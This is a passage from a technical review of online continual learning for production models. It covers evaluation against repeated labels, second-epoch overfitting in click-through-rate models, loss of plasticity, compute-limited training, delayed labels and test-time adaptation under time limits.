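The value is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the final score is the average over the stream. With S = 0 it is ordinary online accuracy. To choose the shift S:

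1. Run the blind classifier with S = 0.
2. Increase S until its accuracy falls to that of random guessing.
3. Use the smallest such S for every method in the comparison.

A much larger shift would make the test unfair, because the data might have drifted in the meantime. The team chose a shift of 256 for the landmark stream and 16,384 for CLOC.

If each run of identical labels in the landmark stream had a 50% chance of ending at every photo, the chance of a run lasting another 13 photos would be about 0.01%, and the last label would be useless by then. The stream needed a shift of 256, which suggests that a few bursts were very long, perhaps because people uploaded whole collections. However, the team may have tried only widely spaced shifts.

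The new measure reversed the ranking. On the landmark stream, models that trained only on the newest examples lost about 70 points, leaving OverAdapt at roughly 12%. Models that trained on random stored examples scored about the same as before. When the team allowed ten updates per batch on the landmark stream and five on CLOC, CosineFC, whose last layer compares the angle between features and class weights, performed best. It reached 38% on landmarks and 16% on CLOC, although it was not designed for streams.

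When methods were limited to one update per batch, the one from *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint* did best on landmarks, at 29%. It trains no network. It stores the features that a fixed network computes for each image, and gives a new image the label of its nearest stored neighbours.

The team concluded that retention and adaptation go together. That result is easier to get with landmarks, because the Eiffel Tower looks much the same every year. On Kuaishou's short-lived videos, a model improved on current tests even as it got worse on old ones. A narrower finding is the most likely to carry over. On the landmark stream, mini-batches of half new and half random stored examples gave nearly the same near-future accuracy as mini-batches of only stored examples, while training only on new data did harm.

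*Recent Advances of Foundation Language Models-based Continual Learning* (2024), a survey, lists near-future accuracy among the standard metrics for online learning. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (2023) cites correlated labels as one influence on online accuracy, alongside true drift. In its collection of school yearbook portraits, a classifier that separated men from women lost accuracy in the years when more male students wore long hair or afros, however quickly the labels arrived.

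Some researchers argue for using label patterns instead of removing them. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) tested methods that adjust an image classifier as it makes predictions, without labels. Two of them estimate which classes are currently common and correct the predictions to match. Their gains grew as the stream became more correlated, and the better one reached 71% when each class arrived in one block. This strategy is sound if classes also arrive in bursts in service and the model can detect the bursts in time.

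In most live systems, a model can't score well just by repeating the latest labels, because the serving weights are too old. With staleness of twenty minutes and 2,000 examples a second, some 2.4 million examples arrive between an event and the first prediction that reflects it. That gap acts as a shift between training and evaluation, and it is far larger than the shift either stream in the study needed. An operator should therefore score the predictions the serving model made at the time, which are already in the log. Many pipelines instead score the training copy on each batch just before training on it, but users never get predictions from weights that fresh. For a click predictor, the blind baseline predicts the click rate of the last K examples for every request, regardless of the user or video.

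### The second pass through click data

Click predictors can also overfit when trained on the same data twice. They tend to get abruptly worse at the start of the second epoch (full pass through the training data), whereas image classifiers often train for hundreds of epochs and overfit gradually. *Towards Understanding the Overfitting Phenomenon of Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction Models* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2022) reported this one-epoch effect in Alibaba's advertising system and investigated its cause. *Mitigating Early Training Collapse in CTR Models* (2026) shows that engineers still run into it.

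The Alibaba team trained a small network on about ten million examples from one day and tested it on the next. The data contained 22 million distinct identifiers, and the rarer half of them accounted for only 2.5% of all occurrences. Changing the batch size, the number of weights or the activation function did not affect the overfitting, and neither did weight decay or dropout, two standard defences against it. Logistic regression, which has no embedding vectors or hidden layers, overfitted only slightly. Faster optimisers such as Adam made the overfitting worse. Removing the item identifiers from the inputs eliminated it but made the model worse overall.

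One explanation for overfitting on a second pass over the data concerns rare identifiers. When the model first meets a video that few people have seen, the video's vector is close to random, so the dense layers learn to give such vectors little weight. The training step then adjusts the vector towards that example's label. On the second pass, the vector already reflects the label, and the dense layers learn to rely on it. For a new request, however, the vector reflects what some other user did, so the model relies on a signal that is mostly noise.

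The team tested this by training a simple classifier to separate clicked from unclicked examples using their embedding vectors alone. They measured separation as 2(1 − 2 err), where err is the classifier's error, so the measure is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. At the start of the second epoch, separation jumped on the training data because of the item identifiers, but stayed flat on the test data. The changes to the dense weights also jumped at that point. The drop shrank when the team froze the dense layers after the first epoch and trained only the embeddings, while training only the dense layers reproduced the drop.

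*Multi-Epoch Learning for Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction Models* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2023) uses this diagnosis to develop a method, tested at Kuaishou, for training on the same data more than once. The method keeps the dense weights from one epoch to the next but resets the whole embedding table to random values, so the dense layers train for several epochs while each set of embeddings trains for only one. On a dataset of purchases and clicks from the shopping site Taobao, a basic network's AUC rose from 87.14 after one epoch to 90.34 after two. Two epochs on half the data gave 88.64, still better than one epoch on all of it. In a nine-day live test at Kuaishou, AUC rose by only 0.14% but revenue rose by 4.6%.

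The Kuaishou and Alibaba teams disagree about which part of the network overfits. *Multi-Epoch learning with Data Augmentation for Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2024), a fuller account of the Kuaishou method, attributes overfitting to repeated training of the embeddings. It finds little or no overfitting when only the dense layers train again on the same vectors, which contradicts the Alibaba experiment. Li and Lyu (2025), in *Adaptive Regularization for Large-Scale Sparse Feature Embedding Models*, also attribute overfitting to the embeddings. They derive the effect from a bound on how well a model with many rare identifiers can generalise, and limit the size of the embedding vectors accordingly. Their method improved results even within a single epoch, and Alibaba's international business has deployed it.

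The size of the effect varies. When Pinterest trained an advertising model for two epochs on 110 days of data, its loss rose by only 0.13% at the boundary between epochs, according to *The Evolution of Embedding Table Optimization and Multi-Epoch Training*. Pinterest's engineers attribute the small rise to varied features and several kinds of label. The loss rose more for the rarer events that follow a click, by 0.75% for checkouts and 1.19% for adding an item to the cart. A learning rate that depends on how often each identifier occurs cut the add-to-cart rise to 0.23%, but the checkout rise only to 0.65%.

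A live trainer that uses each example once avoids the problem, which may be why one pass is so common in industry. Replay brings part of it back, because the embedding row of a rare user or video may go months without an update and can still reflect the label of a stored example when that example is replayed. Replay helped several recommenders in earlier experiments, so it does not always cause this damage, but a click predictor with many rare identifiers is the most likely to suffer it. An operator can check by comparing the loss on replayed examples with the loss on the same examples when they first arrived. If the loss has dropped sharply while AUC on new traffic has fallen, the model has memorized labels.

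### Measuring the loss of the ability to learn

Plasticity is a network's ability to keep learning from new data. A network that loses it may retain everything it has learned, but each new day of data improves it less. Falling accuracy alone doesn't prove a loss of plasticity, because the new data may be harder. Researchers use three methods to distinguish between these causes.

One way to detect loss of the ability to learn is to give the network a long series of equally hard tasks. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) paired up the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, so that each task was to tell two kinds of object apart. The network classified up to 88% of images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task it did little better than a linear model, and at some learning rates it did worse.

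Comparing the network with a fresh one trained on the same data can reveal a loss of the ability to learn. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained an image classifier on half of a dataset and then on all of it. It reached 51.7% accuracy on unseen images, compared with 56.2% for a network trained on the full dataset from the start, although both fitted their training data perfectly. Logistic regression showed almost no gap between the two training methods. Dohare and colleagues added classes to a dataset five at a time and found that continued training beat a fresh start at first, but fell behind after 40 classes and was five points worse by 100 classes.

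The third is a probe, which copies the current weights, trains the copy on something new for T steps and then discards it. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines plasticity as the share of the initial loss that these steps remove:

$$P = \frac{L(\theta) - L(\theta_T)}{L(\theta)}$$

θ stands for the weights before the probe and $\theta_T$ for the weights after it. If the loss falls from 0.50 to 0.10, P is 80%. If a year later the same probe only reaches 0.20, P has dropped to 60%. The comparison is fair only if the starting loss is the same both times, so the paper sets each target to the network's own output plus the sine of a random angle. With a squared-error loss, the starting loss then averages 0.5 per output whatever the weights are.

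### Causes and remedies

Dohare and colleagues found that in networks that had stopped learning, many units had become dormant (almost always inactive), the remaining units had become similar to each other, and the weights had grown. They saw the same changes in a simulated four-legged robot learning to walk on a floor that never changed. Its performance rose for about three million steps and then collapsed. A robot's behaviour determines what data it gets, as a recommender's does, so the data keep changing even when the world doesn't. *Revisiting Clustering of Neural Bandits* (2025) reports dead units and growing weights in recommendation algorithms that balance trying new items against showing proven ones.

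The simplest remedy is L2 regularisation, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Shrink and perturb, which Ash and Adams introduced, does this before each new round of training and adds a little random noise:

$$\theta \leftarrow \lambda\theta + p, \qquad p \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \quad 0 < \lambda < 1$$

In a network that uses the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, and has no constant terms, shrinking the weights scales every output by the same factor. The ranking of the answers stays the same, but their probabilities change. In a click predictor with three such layers, a λ of 0.9 and unshrunk embeddings, a score of −2.20, or a 10% chance of a click, becomes −1.60, or nearly 17%. An advertising system that used those weights would overbid until training corrected them, so an operator should shrink only the training copy and publish it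 once its probabilities are accurate again.

Continual backpropagation, the method Dohare and colleagues propose, resets only the least useful units. It proceeds as follows:

1. For each unit, keep a running average of its activity multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights.
2. Among the units that have existed for long enough, reset the one with the lowest average, giving it new random incoming weights.
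3. Set its outgoing weights to zero, so that the reset changes the network's answers as little as possible.

In the class-by-class experiment, resetting one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512 removed the loss of plasticity entirely. The video feed's model gets 42,000 updates a day, so the same rate would reset about 210 units daily, or two fifths of the layer. A live trainer would need a much lower rate.

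Other teams have had less success with resetting units. Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, tested three such methods, including continual backpropagation, on networks that trained on a growing image collection, and all did poorly. They also found that resetting a small language model completely made it worse than leaving it alone, since the reset erased too much useful knowledge. Their own method treats the problem as uneven stretching. A weight matrix W magnifies its inputs more in some directions than in others, and FIRE replaces it with the closest matrix that magnifies all directions equally:

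$$\widetilde{W} = W\,(W^\top W)^{-1/2}$$

For example, FIRE turns a matrix that scales one axis by 3 and the other by 0.1 into one that leaves both unchanged. Approximating the new matrix adds less than 1% to training time. FIRE matched or beat the other resetting methods in most tests, with little or no drop after each reset. However, Han and colleagues trained on all past data along with the new data, which a live trainer rarely does. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) also aims for matrices that stretch all directions evenly. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) adds a layer before each activation to control how often units fire.

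### Does a live stream cause it?

The experiments that show the largest losses in the ability to learn change the task abruptly, for example by giving every image a new random label. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (February 2026), Liu and Mou tested whether the abruptness causes the loss. With sudden relabelling, a small network's training accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 100% to random guessing within 50 tasks. When they instead blended each set of labels into the next, steps of 50% helped somewhat and steps of 2% kept accuracy nearly perfect. In a text task, they got the same benefit by gradually raising the share of training examples from the new task.

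The paper explains the result with a proof that gradient descent can follow a slowly moving minimum of the loss without leaving its basin. The proof assumes that each small change only slightly stretches or rotates the loss surface, and nothing guarantees this for real traffic. Even the most successful runs performed slightly worse on the digits after 35 tasks.

Larger models only delay the problem, as Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge found in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (June 2026). They trained models of 5 million to 314 million weights (not counting embeddings) on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens of each at a time. After every full rotation, they trained a copy on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly its loss fell. The models at first got better at learning Vietnamese, and then all of them got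 worse. The number T of language blocks before the decline grew with the number of weights P:

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \cdot P^{0.8269}$$

Doubling the size therefore postpones the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion weights, the formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens, though this extrapolates to three times the largest size tested. Pretraining alone can use that many tokens, so a language model's decline may already have started when live updates begin.

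Abrupt switching between languages could also have caused this, so the team trained three of the smaller models on a steady mixture of all eight languages. These models declined as well, though the 27-million-weight model took 475 billion tokens to fall below its starting point, compared with 320 billion under abrupt switching. None of the usual warning signs reliably tracked the decline. In the 53-million-weight model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became dormant, but the 12-million-weight model lost more plasticity even though its share of dormant units stopped rising.

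The two findings are compatible because the losses differ so much in size. Liu and Mou's networks collapsed to guessing, whereas the language models' results on Vietnamese changed by a few per cent at most in the early stages and worsened slowly. Data from a feed or an auction mostly changes like Liu and Mou's gradual streams, as tastes shift over days and old and new habits overlap. Its content is closer to the natural text of the June study, because users' preferences are not reassigned at random. The most plausible forecast for a live stream is therefore a slow loss of the ability to learn that becomes noticeable after long training.

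It is hard to say how long this takes. For a model of 5 million weights, about the size of the dense part of a modest click predictor, the formula gives 4.5 blocks, or about 43,000 training steps. The video feed runs that many steps in a day. But each step in the June study covered half a million tokens, and the study doesn't establish whether the number of steps or the amount of data matters more. New users and videos also get fresh embedding rows, which may protect a recommender's embeddings.

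Sudden changes occur, for example when a service opens in a new country. The operator can then use Liu and Mou's method, raising the new country's share of each mini-batch in small steps.

### Symptoms, tests and remedies

Comparing a continuously updated model with a fresh one can be misleading in a live system, because the updated model may do worse only because it still holds outdated knowledge. A better test compares the current model with its own checkpoint from several months ago on a label that neither has trained on, such as whether people will share a video. The operator trains copies of both on the same week of shares and scores them on the following week. If the older checkpoint scores higher, the current model has probably lost plasticity.

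| Failure | Symptom | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating recent labels | The training copy scores far better on the next batch than the serving model does on live traffic | Compare with a blind baseline, then score with a shift at which that baseline is no better than chance | Mix stored examples into each batch |
| Overfitting on a second pass | AUC on new traffic falls when a second epoch or replay begins, while training loss drops | Compare the loss on repeated examples with their loss at first sight | Use each example once, reset the embeddings between epochs, or limit their size |
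| Loss of plasticity | Over months, each day's training improves the model less | Train copies of old and new checkpoints on a new label | L2 regularisation first, then shrink and perturb or selective resets on the training copy |

Replaying stored examples stops a model from repeating recent labels, but in a click predictor it also amounts to a partial second pass over the data, which can cause overfitting. An operator who adds replay should watch AUC on new traffic for the next few days and reduce the replayed share if AUC falls.

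## Keeping up when training is slow or labels are late

Most protections against forgetting add computation to every training step. Replay enlarges the batch, distillation runs a second model, and some methods compute a trial update before the real one. New examples keep arriving at the same rate however long a step takes, so adding one of these protections can make a trainer that was keeping up fall behind.

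### The compute ratio

Arockiaraj, Parikh and colleagues (2026), in *DuoCL*, reduce the problem to one number. Suppose a device can do P arithmetic operations per second for training. A batch of B examples arrives every B/r seconds, so the device can spend PB/r operations on each batch. If a method needs F operations to train on a batch, its compute ratio is

$$\rho = \frac{F}{PB/r} = \frac{Fr}{PB}$$

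A training step takes ρ times as long as a batch takes to arrive. While the step runs, ρ new batches arrive, and the trainer can use only one of them for its next step. On average it skips

$$S = \max(0,\ \rho - 1)$$

batches for every batch it trains on. Suppose 640 images arrive per second in batches of 128, or one batch every 0.2 seconds. A device that does 10 trillion operations a second can spend 2 trillion on each batch. A method that needs 6 trillion has a compute ratio of 3, so it trains on a third of the stream. The model still classifies every image, using the latest finished weights.

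Skipping also makes the weights older. A step's data are ρ arrival intervals old when the step finishes and 2ρ intervals old when the next step replaces its weights. The average age is 1.5ρ intervals, or 0.9 seconds in this example. That is negligible for a feed that is already twenty minutes stale, so the main drawback of skipping there is the data the model never trains on.

Counting operations can understate the ratio because it leaves out the fixed time each step takes. The invented click trainer, with a fixed time of 40 milliseconds per step, had a ratio of 40.5 when it trained on single examples. Counting only the time per example gives 0.5, so the trainer appears to have spare capacity. An operator should therefore time real steps and divide by the time a batch takes to arrive.

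Batches can be queued instead of skipped, but if the ratio stays above 1, the queue grows without limit. Ghunaim and colleagues give the example of a network that screens 350,000 tweets a minute and takes ten minutes to train on one minute's worth. By the time it finishes, about 3.1 million more tweets are waiting. A queue works for a short peak. If the ratio is 1.4 for four hours in the evening and 0.5 afterwards, the peak leaves 1.6 hours of unfinished training, which the trainer clears in 3.2 hours because half of its time is free. But at the end of the peak the trainer is using data more than an hour old, so a queue suits cases where using all the data matters more than using the latest.

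The formula for S also assumes that the trainer starts its next step as soon as it is free. In Dasari's simulation, each retrain took 1.04 times as long as the scheduled interval, and the system missed every other slot. It would have completed 96% of the planned retrains if it had started each one as soon as the last finished.

### Thirty-nine million photographs

Until 2023, most tests of online learning paused the stream while each method trained, so slow methods were not penalized. Ghunaim and colleagues removed the pause in tests on CLOC, the stream of 39 million dated photographs to sort by place. The baseline, plain replay, took one training step per batch, using the 128 new photographs and 128 random ones from a buffer of 40,000. The team set the speed of the stream so that replay had a compute ratio of exactly 1, then let every other method update only as often as its computation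 time allowed.

| Method | What it does beyond plain replay | Compute ratio | Online accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | nothing | 1 | 20.27% |
| ACE | uses a different loss for new and stored examples | 1 | 19.42% |
| LwF | distils from an earlier model | 1.33 | 18.69% |
| RWalk | penalises changes to important weights | 2 | 16.07% |
| PoLRS | trains three copies to adjust the learning rate | 3 | 13.59% |
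| MIR | replays the examples an update would harm most | 2.5 | 11.89% |
| GSS | keeps the buffer varied, using many extra gradients | 6 | 9.10% |

Methods that needed more computation were less accurate, except that MIR needed less than PoLRS and did worse. The ranking was the same with buffers of 10,000 and 20,000 photographs.

The compute-heavy methods trained on fewer photographs, which could explain the whole result. The team therefore slowed replay down by taking extra gradient steps on each batch until it needed as much computation as its rival and skipped just as many batches. Slowed replay still beat every rival, although its lead over the compute-heavy ones was at most 3.5 points. Normal replay beat slowed replay, so one step on every batch worked better than several steps on a few.

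In another control, the team slowed the stream until the expensive methods could train on every batch, and gave replay extra steps to match their computation. Replay's lead grew to 17 points over GSS, 11 over MIR and 9.5 over PoLRS. RWalk beat replay when replay took one step per batch, but lost when replay used equal computation. This control also avoids a weakness of the main test. The team chose every learning rate on a stream without delays, which probably handicapped methods that then had to take fewer steps.

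An online accuracy of 20.27% is not much higher than the 17% that the blind classifier reaches without looking at the photographs. Four of the seven methods in the table did worse than that. Ghunaim and colleagues acknowledge that replay may have gained from such runs of similar labels. A method that skips batches misses the latest labels, so it may score lower partly because it is less able to exploit these runs.

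Their appendix provides a check by scoring the models on a random 1% of photographs, drawn from the whole stream and kept out of training. In the fast stream, every method came within 1.1 points of replay, including GSS, which was 11 points behind in online accuracy. The methods that need more computation were slightly ahead of replay on old photographs. So the 11-point gap is a poor measure of how well the networks recognise places in general. It mostly reflects how closely each method follows the newest data, which on CLOC involves both real drift and repeated labels.

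*Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* removed the repeated labels by testing further ahead. With one update per batch, plain replay and CosineFC scored highest, both at about 13%, apparently on CLOC. The study did not test MIR, GSS, PoLRS or RWalk, so it supports replay as a baseline but does not confirm the ranking of the slow methods.

### A fixed number of training steps

*Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) gives better support for the ranking because it scored every method on a separate test set, where recent labels give no advantage. It let each method store all past data, because storage is cheap, and limited training instead. Keeping a well-known collection of dated photographs costs at most six cents a month, while a single training run on it costs about $100. In the main experiments, new images arrived in twenty groups of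 60,000, and each method got 400 training steps per group, on batches of 1,500 images. By the fifth group, those steps covered only about 40% of the stored images.

The baseline drew stored images at random, with equal numbers from each class. Methods that needed a lot of computation to choose their examples got half as many training steps as the baseline and did clearly worse. Distillation got two thirds as many steps. It scored 54.9% against the baseline's 55.9% when the new images came in random order, 64.0% against 64.9% when new classes arrived in turn, and 26.4% against 35.7% on time-stamped photographs of landmarks.

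Two thirds of the steps is a harsh allowance for distillation. It adds one forward pass, which is about a third of the work of a training step, so it should get three quarters, or 300 steps instead of 267. That correction might close the one-point gaps, but probably not the nine-point gap on landmarks. The landmark gap shrank from 11.4 points with 40 steps per arrival to 3.9 points with 400. Distillation may therefore be worthwhile in a system with plenty of spare computation, though it still trailed at the largest budget.

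Training only part of the network also saves computation. Prabhu and colleagues trained only the last layer, which allowed three times as many steps. Starting from features learned on ImageNet, this scored 24 points below training the whole network. When the starting network had also trained on a billion Instagram images, the gap shrank to 9 points, and training only the last layer beat training the whole network from the ImageNet-only start by 8 points on average.

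### Learning from every batch without a gradient

DuoCL, published in November 2026, builds on that result. It splits the network into feature layers, which turn an image into a list of d numbers, and a final classifier, a table W that turns those numbers into one score per class. The classifier learns from every batch, and the feature layers train only when there is computation to spare:

1. The network computes the features of a new batch, $F_t$, with one row per image, and predicts each image's class from the scores $F_tW$.
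2. When the labels arrive, the trainer adds $F_t^\top F_t$ to a running total G, and $F_t^\top Y_t$ to a second one, C. Each row of $Y_t$ has a 1 in the column of the right class and 0 elsewhere.
3. Once every K batches, it solves for the classifier directly: $W = (G + \lambda I)^{-1}C$. The small constant λ keeps the weights from growing too large.
4. In the meantime it trains the feature layers on a random sample of the images from the previous K batches.
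5. It then adjusts G and C to fit the new features.

The formula in step 3 is ridge regression. With a single feature f, G is the sum of f² over all images so far, and C is the sum of f over the images of each class. Sums don't depend on the order of their terms, so as long as the features stay fixed, W comes out the same as if the trainer had fitted all past images at once, and the classifier cannot forget. Updating the totals also takes very little computation, because the network has already computed the features to make its prediction. For a ResNet-50, a standard image network with 2,048 features, adding a batch of 128 images takes about a thousandth as much arithmetic as the forward pass.

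For step 4, the trainer uses reservoir sampling to keep m images from each window of K batches, with m as large as the available computation allows. If the device can use the equivalent of one forward pass per batch for training, and a training step takes as much computation as three forward passes, then a window of 20 batches of 128 images allows one step on about 850 of its 2,560 images. During this step, the trainer holds W fixed and penalizes changes in the scores of earlier classes missing from the sample.

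Step 5 is necessary because the old totals were computed from features that the network no longer produces. The trainer passes the sampled images through the old and new feature layers and fits a matrix T that maps the old features to the new ones as closely as possible, while keeping T close to the identity. It then replaces G with $T^\top G T$ and C with $T^\top C$. For example, if there were only one feature and the update doubled it, T would be 2, G would grow fourfold and C would double. W would then halve, so every score would stay the same.

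Arockiaraj and colleagues tested the method on CLEAR-100, a stream of dated photographs in 100 classes, with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They limited training on each batch to the compute of three, two or one forward passes. Replay needs six, because it trains on twice as many images and each training pass takes about as much compute as three forward passes. Online accuracy is in percent.

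| Training budget per batch | Compute ratio of replay | Replay | ACE | DuoCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 forward passes | 2 | 73.06 | 76.63 | 83.96 |
| 2 forward passes | 3 | 66.89 | 72.36 | 83.94 |
| 1 forward pass | 6 | 52.19 | 62.66 | 83.92 |

When the budget fell to a third, replay lost 21 points and DuoCL lost 0.04. At the smallest budget, DuoCL led replay by 32 points and ACE, its strongest rival on this stream, by 21. Repeated labels probably contributed little to DuoCL's score, because its classifier weights the oldest and newest images equally.

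Much of the performance comes from the pretrained features. Arockiaraj and colleagues tested a vision transformer, a larger kind of image network, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, with classes that overlapped from one period to the next. The closed-form classifier reached 81.70% with frozen features. Training the feature layers raised this to 85.29%, adding the penalty on earlier classes raised it to 85.95%, and adding a temporary classifier raised it to 86.63%. The best gradient-based rival reached 61.70%, so the version with frozen features accounts for about four fifths of DuoCL's 25-point lead.

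The CLEAR-100 comparison has no frozen version, but a variant of DuoCL with no limit on computation reached only 84.00%, so extra training of the feature layers hardly mattered there either. Updating the features helped more when images looked unlike the pretraining data, adding 3.6 points on images with artificial noise and 4.0 on images with altered contrast.

In one case, on the sketches of ImageNet-S, the update lowered accuracy. The frozen version of the large transformer scored 59.12% and DuoCL scored 57.98%. A poor realignment may be the cause, because the memory limit of 500 images left at most 250 for each update, while T has about 590,000 entries. But the same limit applied in tests that DuoCL won, and on the same sketches DuoCL improved a smaller transformer by three points. An operator can run the frozen version alongside the full one with almost no extra computation, and keep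 the feature updates only if they improve accuracy.

Two properties limit the method's use in other systems. Old examples keep their full weight in the totals G and C, so the classifier adapts slowly when the right answers change, as when people stop tapping on a kind of video. Multiplying G and C by a number slightly below 1 before adding each batch would fix this but cause some forgetting. The method also needs pretrained features, and a recommender has none for a new video's ID, so it still has to learn that embedding row by gradient steps.

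### When the label is late

Faster training can't help if the labels haven't arrived yet. *DT-GOL* (2026) explains that when labels arrive L steps late, even a model trained on the newest available label has weights that reflect the data from L steps ago, and it must apply them to current data.

*Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* measured how late labels affect accuracy on four image streams. At each step, the model classified a new batch and received the labels for the batch from d steps earlier. The baseline ignored images without labels and trained with replay on the rest. On CLOC, its online accuracy fell from 20.2% with no delay to 11.7% with a delay of 100 batches, and a delay of ten batches was enough to cause about half of that drop. Extra training steps recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

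The pattern of accuracy loss differed between streams. On the landmark photographs, a delay of ten batches lowered accuracy by 7.9 points, and another 90 batches of delay lowered it by only 1.5 more. Ten batches contain 640 photographs, and repeated labels on that stream stop being useful after 256. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from losing the benefit of repeated labels. On satellite images, accuracy kept falling as the delay grew, as one would expect from real drift.

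New images arrive before their labels, so the study tested methods that learn from unlabelled images. Self-supervised methods train the network on tasks that need no labels, such as matching two altered copies of the same image. Pseudo-labelling trains on the model's own predictions. Test-time adaptation adjusts the weights just before a prediction, usually to make the model's predictions on the new images more confident. With equal computation, none of the twelve methods reliably beat the baseline that waited for the labels. A step of self-supervision or pseudo-labelling takes twice as much computation as an ordinary one, so these methods took half as many steps, and the baseline's extra steps on older labelled images helped more.

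The study's own remedy uses the new images only to decide which old ones to replay:

1. Predict the class of each new image.
2. Find the stored examples whose true label matches that prediction.
3. Compare their features with those of the new image, and draw examples at random with a preference for the most similar.
4. Train on these in place of the newest labelled batch.

The trainer stores each image's features when it first classifies the image, so the search adds less than 1% to the computation needed for a prediction when the buffer holds 100,000 images. The table shows the share of lost accuracy that each method regained at the longest delay. A negative share means the method lost more accuracy than the baseline.

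| Stream | Loss from a delay of 100 batches | Regained by test-time adaptation | Regained by the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLOC | 8.6 points | −36% | 16% |
| Landmarks | 9.3 points | −62% | 87% |
| Satellite images | about 7 points | −159% | 45% |
| Yearbook portraits | 34 points | 11% | 0% |

The landmark result is partly due to a simpler change, replacing the newest labelled batch with random stored examples. This also raised accuracy considerably, because the newest labels were already out of date and training on them made the model overfit to an earlier period. Test-time adaptation helped only on the stream of yearbook portraits. The largest gain from self-supervision or pseudo-labelling was 2.3 points, also on the portraits.

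The remedy corrects only for a change in the inputs. If more people start to photograph bridges, it replays more stored images of bridges. If the right label for a given image has changed, the most similar stored examples still have the old label, and replaying them reinforces it. This may be why the remedy regained nothing on the portraits, where men's hairstyles were changing.

*When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) measures accuracy even when labels are late. It queues each example with the prediction the model made when the example arrived, then scores that prediction once the label comes.

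### Purchases that come days after the click

In advertising, a late label can look like a negative one. An advertiser often pays only when someone buys, so the model has to predict the chance of a purchase after a click. A click without a purchase could mean that the person won't buy, or that they haven't bought yet. Purchases can follow hours or even weeks later, which biases the most recent data (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *Addressing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Influence Functions*).

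To see how large the bias can be, suppose 2% of clicks lead to a purchase, and the delay between click and purchase is exponentially distributed with a mean of three days. The share of these purchases visible $t$ days after the click is then $1 - e^{-t/3}$.

| Wait before recording "no purchase" | Purchases seen by then | Rate the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.4% | 0.03% |
| 1 day | 28% | 0.57% |
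| 7 days | 90% | 1.8% |
| 14 days | 99% | 1.98% |

Waiting two weeks for purchases makes the labels nearly correct but leaves the model two weeks out of date. Another option is to record "no purchase" at once and add a second, positive example if the purchase happens. Each buyer then counts once as a non-buyer and once as a buyer, so if the true purchase rate is p, the model learns p/(1 + p). When p is 2%, the learned rate is 1.96%, which the serving software can easily correct.

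This works only while old purchases arrive as steadily as new clicks. A new ad gets clicks before purchases. At the end of its first day, only 15% of the purchases that the day's clicks will produce have happened, so the model learns a rate of about 0.3%. A bid based on this rate would be about a seventh of the right amount, and the ad would lose the views needed to correct the estimate.

A trainer can also include the delay in the loss. For a click that is e days old and has no purchase, the loss becomes

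$$-\ln\!\left(1 - p\,(1 - e^{-e/3})\right)$$

If the model assumes an exponentially distributed purchase delay averaging three days, a day-old click without a purchase counts about 28% as much in training as a confirmed non-buyer, provided the predicted purchase probability is small. This correction is inaccurate when the assumed delay is wrong. For example, if a sale shortens the average delay to one day, 63% of purchases are visible after a day instead of the assumed 28%, and the model's estimate of the purchase probability more than doubles.

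Ding and colleagues correct the weights when a late purchase arrives. An influence function estimates how the trained weights would differ if one training example had been different. For a click that turns from "no purchase" into "purchase", the change in the weights θ is approximately

$$\Delta\theta \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} g$$

where n is the number of training examples, g is the gradient of the model's raw score for that click, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. An ordinary training step on the purchase would leave the effect of the earlier wrong label in place, while this update removes it. Ding and colleagues report better predictions than existing methods on standard datasets, without full retraining. The estimate assumes that the weights are close to a minimum of the loss. A model in constant training on a changing stream may not be, so an operator should compare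 the corrected model with a fully retrained one from time to time.

Delays can also follow one another. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) deals with net conversions, which are purchases that buyers do not later return. The model has to wait for the purchase and then for a possible refund.

### Adapting without labels against the clock

Test-time adaptation did badly in the label-delay study, but it has done well on the narrower task of classifying images affected by blur, noise or bad weather when the classes stay the same. The usual tests of this task pause the stream while the method adapts. Alfarra, Itani and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints*, removed the pause, so a method k times slower than the stream could adapt only to every k-th batch. Some methods were much slower than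 the stream, including one that cleans each image with a generative model and was 810 times slower.

Without adaptation, the classifier misclassified 82.0% of corrupted ImageNet photographs. SAR, a method from 2023, cut the error rate to 56.2% with unlimited time, but only to 63.4% when it had to keep up with the stream. SHOT, from 2020, did better under the same limit, with an error rate of 59.1%.

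*Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) repeated the test on a real graphics card, measuring time in milliseconds. Classifying a batch of 64 images took about 39 milliseconds. Methods that compute gradients returned predictions almost as fast, but then occupied the card for another 56 to 154 milliseconds before it could accept the next batch. When batches arrived every 40 milliseconds, the card dropped those that arrived while it was busy. The overall score is the share of batches served multiplied by the accuracy on them.

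| Method | Batches served | Accuracy on those | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 100% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| AdaBN, no gradients | 97.2% | 31.7% | 30.8% |
| ETA, gradients | 41.0% | 45.6% | 18.7% |
| CMF, gradients | 25.1% | 46.0% | 11.5% |

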